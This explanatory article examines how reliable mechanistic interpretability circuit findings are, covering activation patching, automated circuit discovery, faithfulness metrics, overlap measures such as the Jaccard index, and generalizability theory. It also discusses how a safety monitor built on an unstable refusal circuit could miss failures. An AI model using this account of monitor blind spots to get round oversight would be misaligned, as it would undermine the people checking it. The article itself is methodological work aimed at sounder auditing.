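# How reliable interpretability findings must be before they can support safety claims

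## What a circuit is and why its reliability matters for safety

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it, whereas behavioural testing compares the network's inputs with its outputs. Researchers look for the internal parts that produce a behaviour and intervene on them to see whether the behaviour changes. The result is often a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to produce the behaviour.

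Researchers increasingly propose using such findings for safety auditing and regulatory compliance, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which makes the reliability of the findings important. A measurement is reliable to the degree that repeating it under conditions meant to be interchangeable gives the same result. Researchers find a circuit through a long measurement procedure and make choices along the way.

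### A transformer as a graph

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which later components take their input. After any layer, the stream therefore equals the initial representation of the text plus the outputs of all the components so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

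A component's input is a sum, so a researcher can separate out what each earlier component contributed to it. Each contribution is an edge in a graph whose nodes are the components. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and circuit researchers still use as a standard test subject, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give its graph 32,491 edges. This total matches a count in which each head has three separate inputs, called the query, key and value. The query and key together determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies from them. On that count, 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output.

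A different graph of the same model is equally legitimate. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate node for each component at each token position. With this graph, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges for a one-sentence prompt, and the larger Llama-3-8B has more than 25 million.

### The indirect object task

The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the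 difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

"Interpretability in the Wild" attributes most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use that signal to steer later heads, called "name mover" heads, away from the repeated name, so that they copy the remaining name to the output.

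### Activation patching

The evidence for claims like these comes from activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. A researcher replaces part of the model's internal activity on one input with activity recorded on another.

1. **The clean run.** The researcher gives the model the original sentence and records the activation (the numerical output) of every component, along with the logit difference.
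2. **The corrupted run.** The researcher alters the sentence so that the behaviour disappears while nearly everything else stays the same. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally". No name now occurs twice, "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely, and the logit difference falls to around zero.
3. **The patched run.** The model processes the clean sentence again, but the researcher swaps in one activation from the corrupted run. To test a single edge, the researcher changes only what the component at the far end of that edge receives.

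The edge's score is the change in the logit difference that patching causes. For example, if patching lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.06, the edge would score 0.5 on that sentence. Patching is a form of ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or the value from another input to see what changes.

The procedure can also run the other way, with clean activations patched into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things, since corrupting a clean run shows which parts are necessary, while restoring a corrupted run shows which are sufficient. Restoring one component at a time misses both of two components if the behaviour needs them together, and corrupting one at a time misses both if either is enough. Real models contain such redundancy.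 When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated.

The choice of corrupted sentence also affects the result, because patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss several ways to corrupt a sentence about John and Mary. Replacing the names but keeping the grammatical pattern reveals where the model represents the names. Swapping the giver and receiver but keeping the same names picks out components that track the value and position of the indirect object. A researcher who tried only one of these corruptions could correctly identify some of the components that do the task but miss others.

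### From scores to a circuit

Each patched run produces a score for one edge on one sentence. Circuit discovery combines many of these scores into a circuit, and Méloux and colleagues describe this process as a statistical estimation problem. The usual pipeline has four steps.

1. **Score.** For each edge *e*, clean input *x* and corrupted partner *x′*, compute the effect *S(e, x, x′)* of patching the edge.
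2. **Average.** Take the mean of *S(e, x, x′)* over a dataset of input pairs. The quantity of interest is the expected score over all inputs of this kind, and the dataset is only a sample of them.
3. **Cut.** Keep the edges whose average score exceeds a threshold, or the *k* edges with the largest scores, and discard the rest.
4. **Check.** Ablate everything outside the circuit and measure faithfulness, that is, how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

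Hanna and colleagues put faithfulness on a common scale:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*)

Here *m* is the circuit's performance, *b* the full model's performance on clean inputs and *b′* its performance on corrupted ones. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. They looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

Exact scoring is expensive. A dataset of 1,000 sentences and a graph of 32,491 edges call for more than 32 million patched runs, and for that reason much of the field relies on three automated methods:

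- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output, patches each edge in turn and permanently deletes it if the model's predictions shift by less than a threshold.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the scores at once by multiplying each edge's change in activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes there.
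- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even where the edge matters.

ACDC combines the first three steps, since each edge's score depends on which edges the algorithm has already deleted. In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC visited edges affected the result. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs, but the approximation is rough. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores were only weakly related to those from exact patching (R² = 0.27). Even so, EAP recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC overall. But on the indirect object task, with logit difference as the metric, Hanna and colleagues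 report that circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8 in faithfulness, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6.

Newer research also builds circuits whose nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. These circuits are traced for a single prompt instead of a whole task. Barez and colleagues point out that they are easier to read but depend on a replacement model that only approximates the original.

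### What a faithfulness score depends on

The final check tests the circuit's faithfulness, which is what justifies studying it in place of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside the 26-head circuit with their average activations over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept about 3.10 of the original logit difference of 3.56, a faithfulness score of 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways. They ablated edges instead of whole components, took replacement values from single sentences instead of averages, and ablated at every token position instead of only some. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning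 it favours the wrong name. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave substantially higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averages.

Sometimes one of these scores is the right one to use. Miller and colleagues, for example, hold that a circuit specified as edges should face an edge-level test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the level of the test can matter. Keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected component, instead of only the edges the algorithm chose, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

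The choice of ablation also partly defines the task. Replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with zero removes that information, so the circuit must supply it too. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is identical for every input. That edge belongs in the correct circuit under zero ablation, but not when its value is replaced with the value from another input. Even someone who knows the whole program can't tell whether the edge belongs in the circuit without first choosing an ablation.

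Different circuits can also have similarly high faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. They therefore also tested completeness by knocking out the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and comparing the results. For some sets of heads, found by deliberate search, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which showed that their circuit was incomplete even though it had passed the faithfulness check.

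### Where someone chooses

ACDC automates the search for edges, but a researcher still supplies the graph, the dataset, the metric and the threshold.

| Choice | Steps affected | Options in use |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | All | Heads and MLP blocks; separate token positions; neurons; features |
| Inputs | Score, average, check | Templates, names, number of sentences |
| Corruption | Score, check | One new name; all new names; exchanged roles |
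| Ablation | Score, check | Zero; average; value from another input; whole components or edges |
| Metric | Score, check | Logit difference; probability; accuracy; divergence between full output distributions |
| Estimator | Score, average | Exact patching; EAP; EAP-IG; mean or median over inputs |
| Threshold | Cut | Minimum score; fixed number of edges; greedy search |

Few of these choices have a single defensible answer. For instance, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference as the metric because probability distorts the size of effects. The same contribution to a raw score can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level. But logit difference doesn't register anything that raises both names' scores equally, and a patch that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference. Even two defensible options for each of the seven choices would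 allow 128 specifications, or complete sets of analytic choices. Miller and colleagues compared the ablation methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

### Audits and safety cases

An audit is an examination of a model, or of its developer's claims about it, by people whose job is to check them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A circuit can serve as evidence in either.

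Suppose a developer reports that a circuit of 400 edges produces a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and monitors those edges for signs that refusal is starting to fail. The developer found the circuit using one specification, and it has a good faithfulness score. If an equally sound specification would have picked out 400 largely different edges, refusals might fail through edges that the monitor does not cover. Or the two sets might be interchangeable descriptions of the same process, in which case the monitor might still work. The faithfulness score cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in data or settings can yield very different circuits, and they warn that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

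Agreement between teams would not be enough either. Two teams can find the same circuit because both made the same mistake in their ablations, and even a correct account of how GPT-2 small picks a name is not evidence about whether a deployed model is dangerous. A finding's repeatability, truth and relevance to safety each need separate evidence. But an auditor will usually have only one circuit from one team. What can the auditor conclude from that circuit if a second competent team would have reported a different one?

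## When two circuits count as the same circuit

Suppose the second team's refusal circuit also has 400 edges and shares 250 of them with the first. An auditor could call this a near match or a failed replication, depending on what must stay the same for a finding to count as replicated. The main criteria range roughly from strict to loose.

### From the same edges to the same sentence

Under the strictest standard, two circuits are the same only if they have the same set of edges. This standard doesn't account for how much each edge matters, so losing the strongest edge counts no more than losing the weakest. It also doesn't account for redundancy. If two runs pick different but interchangeable edges, their circuits count as different even though neither is wrong.

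Comparing circuits only by their components ignores how those components connect. For example, given two early attention heads, A and B, and two later heads, C and D, one circuit could connect A to C and B to D, while another connects A to D and B to C. These circuits contain the same four heads but have no edges in common.

Comparing how edges rank by score avoids a sharp cutoff between edges inside and outside the circuit. An edge that slips from 200th to 201st place drops out of a 200-edge circuit, but its rank has barely changed. However, rankings don't show the size of the effects, and most of the ranked edges are unimportant. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 edges below the top 200, so a useful measure gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

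Two circuits might also count as the same if they give the same output on each input, even if their parts differ. Equal accuracy is not enough, because two circuits that each pick the right name in 900 of 1,000 sentences could make their errors on different sentences and disagree on 200 of them. This standard does not compare how the circuits get from input to output, and it covers only tested inputs.

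If two circuits count as the same when they use the same algorithm, it doesn't matter where each step happens. For example, different attention heads in different models could carry out the algorithm "find the repeated name, then copy the other one." Using the same algorithm neither guarantees nor requires the same outputs, since two circuits can use one algorithm but make mistakes on different sentences, or reach identical answers with different algorithms.

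The loosest standard counts two circuits as the same if a report could describe both with the same sentence, such as "a few late attention heads copy the name". The circuits can differ in anything the sentence leaves out, so vague findings are easy to replicate. "Some attention heads contribute to this task" would remain true under almost any change of method, but an auditor could do very little with it.

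### The Jaccard index

For sets of edges or components, the usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. The two refusal circuits share 250 edges and contain 550 between them, so J = 0.45. That looks low for circuits that have 62.5% of their edges in common, because each edge that differs between them adds to the denominator. Two circuits of *k* edges that share a fraction *s* have *sk* edges in common and 2*k* − *sk* in total, which gives

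J = *s* / (2 − *s*)

A Jaccard index of 0.5 therefore means that two-thirds of the edges match, and 0.8 means that about 178 of 200 do.

The Jaccard index leaves out edges that neither circuit contains. Two 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small with no edges in common both exclude 32,091 of the model's 32,491 edges, so their simple percentage of agreement is 98.8%, while their Jaccard index is 0. *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022) recommends the index so that two very different networks do not look similar merely because both are sparse.

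Differences in size make J harder to interpret. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 200-edge one, J is 0.5, the same as for two 200-edge circuits that share two-thirds of their edges. Containment, the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit, is 1 in the first case and 0.67 in the second. Size differences can be systematic. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, got larger circuits when they used rarer tokens. The simplest remedy is to compare the same number of top-ranked edges from each run.

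*MINAR* (2026), a study of networks trained to run classical algorithms, uses a weighted version of the index. It weights each edge by the absolute value of the corresponding model weight, so a mismatch on a weak connection counts less than one on a strong connection.

### Overlap and chance

Two circuits chosen at random will also share some edges. If each has *k* edges out of *E*, any edge in the first has a probability of *k*/*E* of being in the second. Putting *s* = *k*/*E* into the formula above gives a chance level of about

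J = *k* / (2*E* − *k*)

For 200 edges in GPT-2 small, this is 0.003, or about 1.2 shared edges. The chance level rises steeply with the size of the circuit:

| Edges in each circuit | Shared edges expected by chance | Chance level of J | Shared edges when J is about 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 3 or 4 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 3,078 | 0.18 | 3,333 |

A Jaccard index of 0.2 is thus strong evidence of agreement between 10-edge circuits, but between 10,000-edge circuits it means only 8% more shared edges than chance would produce. Raising the threshold to 0.8 allows the small circuits to differ by only one edge, but the large ones by up to 1,111. Chance overlap is also higher when circuits are made of coarser units, such as attention heads. Two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.10.

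Statisticians met the same problem in feature selection, where an algorithm picks the variables that a predictive model will use. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, points out that uncorrected overlap favours large sets. Anyone who picks 9 features out of 10 twice must pick at least 8 of the same ones, so J can't fall below 0.8. Kuncheva's index subtracts the expected overlap:

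(*r* − *k*²/*n*) / (*k* − *k*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the number of shared items, *k* the size of each set and *n* the number of items available. The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones, whatever their size.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 measures of stability against five requirements, and none met them all. The Jaccard index failed only the requirement to correct for chance. Their own measure generalises Kuncheva's to sets of varying size and comes with confidence intervals. It is equal to Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. For circuits, each discovery run would be a rater that classifies every edge as inside or outside the circuit. Nogueira and colleagues adopt a conventional scale on which values above 0.75 are excellent and those below 0.40 are poor.

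These corrections still depend on what "chance" means. The formulas above treat every edge as equally likely, which is unrealistic. When Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small under varying settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges ever appeared. Two random 200-edge circuits from that shortlist would share about 86 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.27 instead of 0.003. For two real circuits that share 133 of their 200 edges, Kuncheva's index is 0.66 if *n* counts the whole graph but 0.41 if it counts only the shortlist, which is close to poor. The shortlist is a rather harsh baseline because it gives no credit for consistently excluding the other 32,000 edges. Comparing with the whole graph shows whether the method finds anything systematic, but the shortlist is needed to test whether two runs agree on anything more specific than the shortlist itself.

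Overlap far above chance doesn't establish that two circuits do the same thing. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found for different variants of the same task, where each circuit consists of the top 5% of edges. Two of these circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46, compared with 0.026 expected by chance for circuits of that size. Yet on one of the two variants, the circuit found for that variant reached 93% faithfulness, while the other circuit reached only 39%.

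### How a tie-breaking rule produced a shared circuit

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how far such decisions can change a conclusion. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, if the model is given proofs of *p* and of *q* and the goal "*p* and *q*", it should output the command that joins them. Four of the nine tasks need one rule of logic, and the other five need a combination of rules. They generated the problems from fixed rules and randomised the names and irrelevant premises, so differences between circuits can't come from an unnoticed change in the task.

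From each model they extracted three objects:

- The **core circuit** contains attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserve the right answer when everything else is ablated.
- The **extended support graph** also includes the parts that read, route and write information around them.
- The **fixed-loss pruning graph** is the smallest set tested that keeps the model's prediction error within a chosen budget.

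A "compact" circuit can still be large. In some of the experiments, the core circuit kept between 51% and 78% of the available nodes on average. Two equally large sets chosen at random from the same nodes would have a Jaccard index of roughly 0.35 to 0.63 across that range.

Sheng and Fu mainly compared an ordinary model with one in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. They counted the circuit connections passing through each of the 1,024 attention heads and compared the top ten heads in each model. The average Jaccard index was 0.666 on problems that both models solved, equivalent to eight shared heads out of ten, and 0.554 on near misses. Random draws from the heads on these lists gave about 0.2, so the overlap looked highly significant (p < 0.001).

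But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027, or about half a head in ten. The significance test had missed the problem because it was run on lists that the tie-breaking rule had already shaped. A separate scoring method that produced no ties at the cut-off gave an overlap of 0.006, against 0.005 by chance.

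The choice of baseline also affected whether the overlap looked significant. For groups of similar connections, the overlap on solved problems was 0.163. This would usually count as significant against random draws that treated all groups equally, which averaged 0.126 (p = 0.04), but not against draws that favoured high-scoring groups, which averaged 0.155 (p = 0.32).

Extracting circuits twice from the same model gave a much higher overlap of 0.78–0.80. In the sparse model, however, random selection from the available groups gave 0.75–0.77, so the overlap was weak evidence of repeatability. The rankings were better evidence, because a measure that emphasises the top of the list gave 0.86–0.88 for both models, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings. The extraction therefore repeated the order of importance well.

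Even a broad comparison of circuit sizes depended on the settings. Sheng and Fu compared models whose earlier training had covered the full curriculum, only single-rule problems or only combined problems. With the strictest error budget, the pruning graph included the largest share of nodes in the curriculum-trained models. With the four looser budgets, it included the largest share in the models trained on single-rule problems. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the type of circuit, the extraction rule and threshold, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits.

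### Circuits in different models

The low overlap of heads in the Lean study does not show that the two models compute differently. Sheng and Fu trained the models separately, and a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 in one model to do the same job as head 3 in the other. Researchers can count edges and components as the same across models only if they match them by something other than their labels.

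Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

- **Function:** components in both models meet the same functional definition, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they emerge at a similar point in training.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in similar ways.
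- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott regards shared function as the minimum requirement and probably the only strict one. The other correspondences add confidence and let researchers say precisely what carries over from one model to another.

Trott tested the scheme on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their position was less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A claim about when these heads appear would therefore generalise better than a claim about where. But Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test their effect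 on the output, so the experiment does not show whether they correspond in function, which is essential to the theory.

Trott accepts that research that aims only to describe one model need not generalise, and an auditor examining a single model might say the same of an audit. But a developer who retrains a model and keeps the old monitor is relying on the original findings to generalise to the retrained model, even if no one has tested whether they do.

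Function can also be too loose a standard, because any two models with the same outputs match under a coarse enough description, such as "takes a sentence and returns a name". Sun and Toneva (2026) prove in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that if researchers may choose any level of description, having the same algorithm means no more than having the same outputs. They therefore fix the level first, then count two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

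Sun and Toneva estimate this equivalence from the similarity of the models' internal representations. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between them and the other two, so the measure detected related algorithms as well as exact matches. On the indirect object task, similarity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

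### Matching the standard to the claim

The right standard depends on what someone intends to do with the circuit.

| Claim | What should stay the same | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring these 400 edges will reveal a failure of refusal | Edges | Overlap at fixed size, corrected for chance |
| Disabling these heads removes the behaviour | Components, and the output without them | Overlap of heads, plus ablation of each team's set |
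| These connections matter most | Ranking | Agreement weighted towards the top, with ties broken at random |
| The circuit can stand in for the model on these inputs | Output on each input | Agreement input by input |
| Two models solve the task in the same way | Algorithm, at a stated level of detail | Tests of function, then of position, development and relations |
| Refusal depends on a small part of the model | The reported sentence | Share of specifications that support it |

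The difference between the two refusal circuits matters for the developer's monitor, because a monitor based on the second team's circuit would cover 150 edges that one based on the first team's would not. If the developer claims only that refusal depends on a small part of the model, the two circuits count as the same. The auditor should therefore choose a standard for comparing circuits before seeing the second one, because almost any two circuits will match if the standard is loose enough.

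## Reliability as a share of variance

The Jaccard index can show that two circuits differ, but not why. The two teams' refusal circuits might differ because the teams used different prompts or different methods, or because the scores are inherently noisy. Each cause needs a different remedy. Educational testers have long had the same problem, since an essay mark depends on the topic and the marker as well as the student. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and attitudes, express reliability as a share of variance and divide the rest among its causes.

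### True score and error

Classical test theory starts from a single equation, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give as

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T is the true score, the average over endless repetitions of the measurement, and E is the error on this occasion. Errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores, so the two variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up to the variance of X. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

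reliability = σ²(T) / σ²(X) = σ²(T) / (σ²(T) + σ²(E))

For a circuit, X could be an edge's average patching score on one dataset, and T its average over all the datasets the researcher might have used. If the true scores have a variance of 6 across edges and the errors have a variance of 4, reliability is 0.6. If the true-score variance were 24 and the error variance were still 4, reliability would be 0.86. Reliability therefore depends on how much the edges' true scores differ as well as on how noisy the measured scores are.

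Nobody can observe T, but two measurements are enough to estimate the ratio. Suppose a researcher scores every edge on two datasets of the same kind. The errors are independent, so the two sets of scores have only T in common, and their covariance equals σ²(T). Dividing that by σ²(X) gives the correlation between the two sets, which therefore estimates reliability. Splitting one dataset in half works similarly. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares circuits from two halves, but only to check the circuits' stability, not their quality.

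Averaging over *k* such measurements leaves the true-score variance alone and divides the error variance by *k*. Putting that into the ratio gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where ρ is the reliability of one measurement:

ρ(*k*) = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Mechanistic Validity's *measurement theory*, part of an online guide to judging circuit claims, applies the formula to prompts. If a score has a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts, 100 prompts should raise it to 0.75. By the same formula, reaching 0.9 would take 300 prompts.

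This forecast works only if the repetitions vary everything that causes error. If EAP scores a particular edge too high, it may do so on every prompt, and averaging over 300 prompts won't remove the error. Classical test theory has only one error term, so it can't separate this kind of error from an unlucky choice of prompts.

The same test can therefore have several reliabilities. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), compares three traditional versions. Internal consistency comes from one sitting of one test, test–retest reliability from the same questions on two occasions, and parallel-forms reliability from different questions on two occasions. Internal consistency is almost always the highest and parallel-forms reliability the lowest, because each version counts different things as error. Circuit researchers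 have even more versions to choose from. Rerunning the same deterministic code on the same prompts gives perfect reliability, using new prompts will usually lower it, and using a new method may lower it further.

### Several kinds of error

Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to replace the single error term with several. Cronbach and colleagues developed it in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard reference for the formulas.

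NCME teaches the theory with a writing test. A hundred people write essays on the same four prompts, and the same two raters mark every essay. The people are the objects of measurement, which are the things the test is meant to tell apart. Prompts and raters are facets, or sources of variation in the measurement. The variance of the marks divides into seven components:

| Component | Variance | What it reflects |
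|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.25 | Some people write better than others |
| Prompt | 0.06 | Some prompts earn everyone higher marks |
| Rater | 0.02 | Some raters are more generous to everyone |
| Person by prompt | 0.15 | Different people do well on different prompts |
| Person by rater | 0.04 | Raters favour different people's writing |
| Prompt by rater | 0.00 | Raters are more generous on some prompts |
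| Residual | 0.12 | Everything else |

A generalizability study, or G study, estimates these components. A decision study, or D study, then uses them to predict the reliability of untested designs. With three prompts and two raters, the error that affects people's relative standing is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. Doubling the number of raters would raise it to 0.78, while doubling the number of prompts would raise it to 0.82, because people's relative scores change more across prompts than across raters. This large person-by-task component means that a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get, which Peh and colleagues describe as the theory's most important finding about performance tests.

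This design is crossed, because every rater marks every person on every prompt. If each prompt had its own raters, the raters would be nested within prompts, and we couldn't separate a rater's general severity from their reaction to that prompt. The variance components from a crossed study can be used to predict the reliability of a nested one, but a nested study can't estimate all of those components separately. Published work on circuits often resembles a nested design. If one laboratory runs EAP on its own prompts and another runs ACDC on different ones, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between their results comes from the prompts.

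A facet is random if its conditions stand for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. In NCME's example, treating the three prompts as fixed raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The essays and marks are the same, but the person-by-prompt variance now counts as a real difference between people instead of error. The claim also narrows from how well people write to how well they write on these three prompts.

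### A model for an edge's score

Now let the objects of measurement be edges and the facets be datasets and methods. If a researcher runs every method on every dataset, the score of edge *e* on dataset *d* with method *m* is

X(*edm*) = μ + ν(*e*) + ν(*d*) + ν(*m*) + ν(*ed*) + ν(*em*) + ν(*dm*) + ν(*edm*)

Here μ is the overall mean, and each ν is a deviation that averages zero.

- ν(*e*) is the edge's importance across all datasets and methods.
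- ν(*d*) and ν(*m*) raise or lower every edge's score on a particular dataset or with a particular method. ν(*dm*) does the same for a particular combination of the two.
- ν(*ed*) appears when an edge matters more on some datasets than on others, for instance because it carries information about word order that only some sentences require.
- ν(*em*) appears when a method overrates or underrates particular edges, as EAP can when the gradient is near zero.
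- ν(*edm*) is the residual, which includes random noise.

Averaging over *n*(*d*) datasets and *n*(*m*) methods gives the relative coefficient:

relative = σ²(*e*) / [σ²(*e*) + σ²(*ed*)/*n*(*d*) + σ²(*em*)/*n*(*m*) + σ²(*edm*)/(*n*(*d*)*n*(*m*))]

The absolute coefficient, also called the index of dependability, has three more terms in the denominator:

σ²(*d*)/*n*(*d*) + σ²(*m*)/*n*(*m*) + σ²(*dm*)/(*n*(*d*)*n*(*m*))

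The right coefficient depends on how the researcher chooses which edges to keep. The relative coefficient is right for keeping the top *k* edges, because adding 0.1 to every score leaves the order unchanged. If the researcher instead keeps every edge that scores above 0.5, the same shift would bring in all the edges between 0.4 and 0.5, so the absolute coefficient is the right one.

Circuit discovery complicates this rule because the usual procedure, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe it in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. Adding a positive constant to every score can then change which edges are kept, because it moves positive scores further from zero and can move negative ones closer. The variance analysis should therefore use absolute scores too.

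Methods may also use different scales. If one method's scores are twice another's, both select the same top *k* edges, but the formula counts the difference as edge-by-method variance because doubling raises the scores of important edges more than those of unimportant ones. Standardising the scores within each method avoids this, but it also sets σ²(*m*) to zero, so the absolute coefficient no longer has its usual meaning.

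*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows a similar contrast between the ranking of results and their exact values. It tests whole circuits in GPT-2 small with two gradient-based methods and with direct ablation of each edge. With all three methods, a circuit found for one task was faithful only on that task, whereas a circuit found from an equal mix of two tasks was faithful on both. The exact faithfulness values are not comparable across methods, partly because direct ablation required so much computation that each circuit used 200 examples instead of 600. A claim about which circuit transfers better could therefore hold across methods, but not a claim that a circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.84.

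### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a G study gives these variance components:

- edge: 4
- edge by dataset: 2
- edge by method: 6
- residual: 4

The relative coefficient then depends on the design:

| Datasets | Methods | Treatment of methods | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Random | 4 / (4 + 2 + 6 + 4) | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | Random | 4 / (4 + 0.2 + 6 + 0.4) | 0.38 |
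| 1 | 10 | Random | 4 / (4 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.4) | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10 | Random | 4 / (4 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.04) | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | Fixed | (4 + 6) / (4 + 6 + 0.2 + 0.4) | 0.94 |

More data can't remove disagreement between methods. With one method, even an unlimited number of datasets would leave the coefficient at 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the single-dataset value of 0.25 gives 0.77 for ten datasets, about twice the correct figure, because the formula assumes that all the error shrinks as datasets are added.

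A D study can also show how to divide a limited number of runs between methods and datasets. With 20 runs, one method on 20 datasets gives a reliability of 0.39, while four methods on five datasets give 0.66. The best even division is ten methods on two datasets, at 0.69. Using 20 methods on a single dataset gives only 0.62, because averaging over methods doesn't remove the effects of that dataset's peculiarities.

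Reliability would be lower with a fixed score cut-off. If the dataset component were 1, the method component 5 and the dataset-by-method component 1, the absolute coefficient for ten datasets and one method would be 4/(10.6 + 5.2) = 0.25, compared with a relative coefficient of 0.38.

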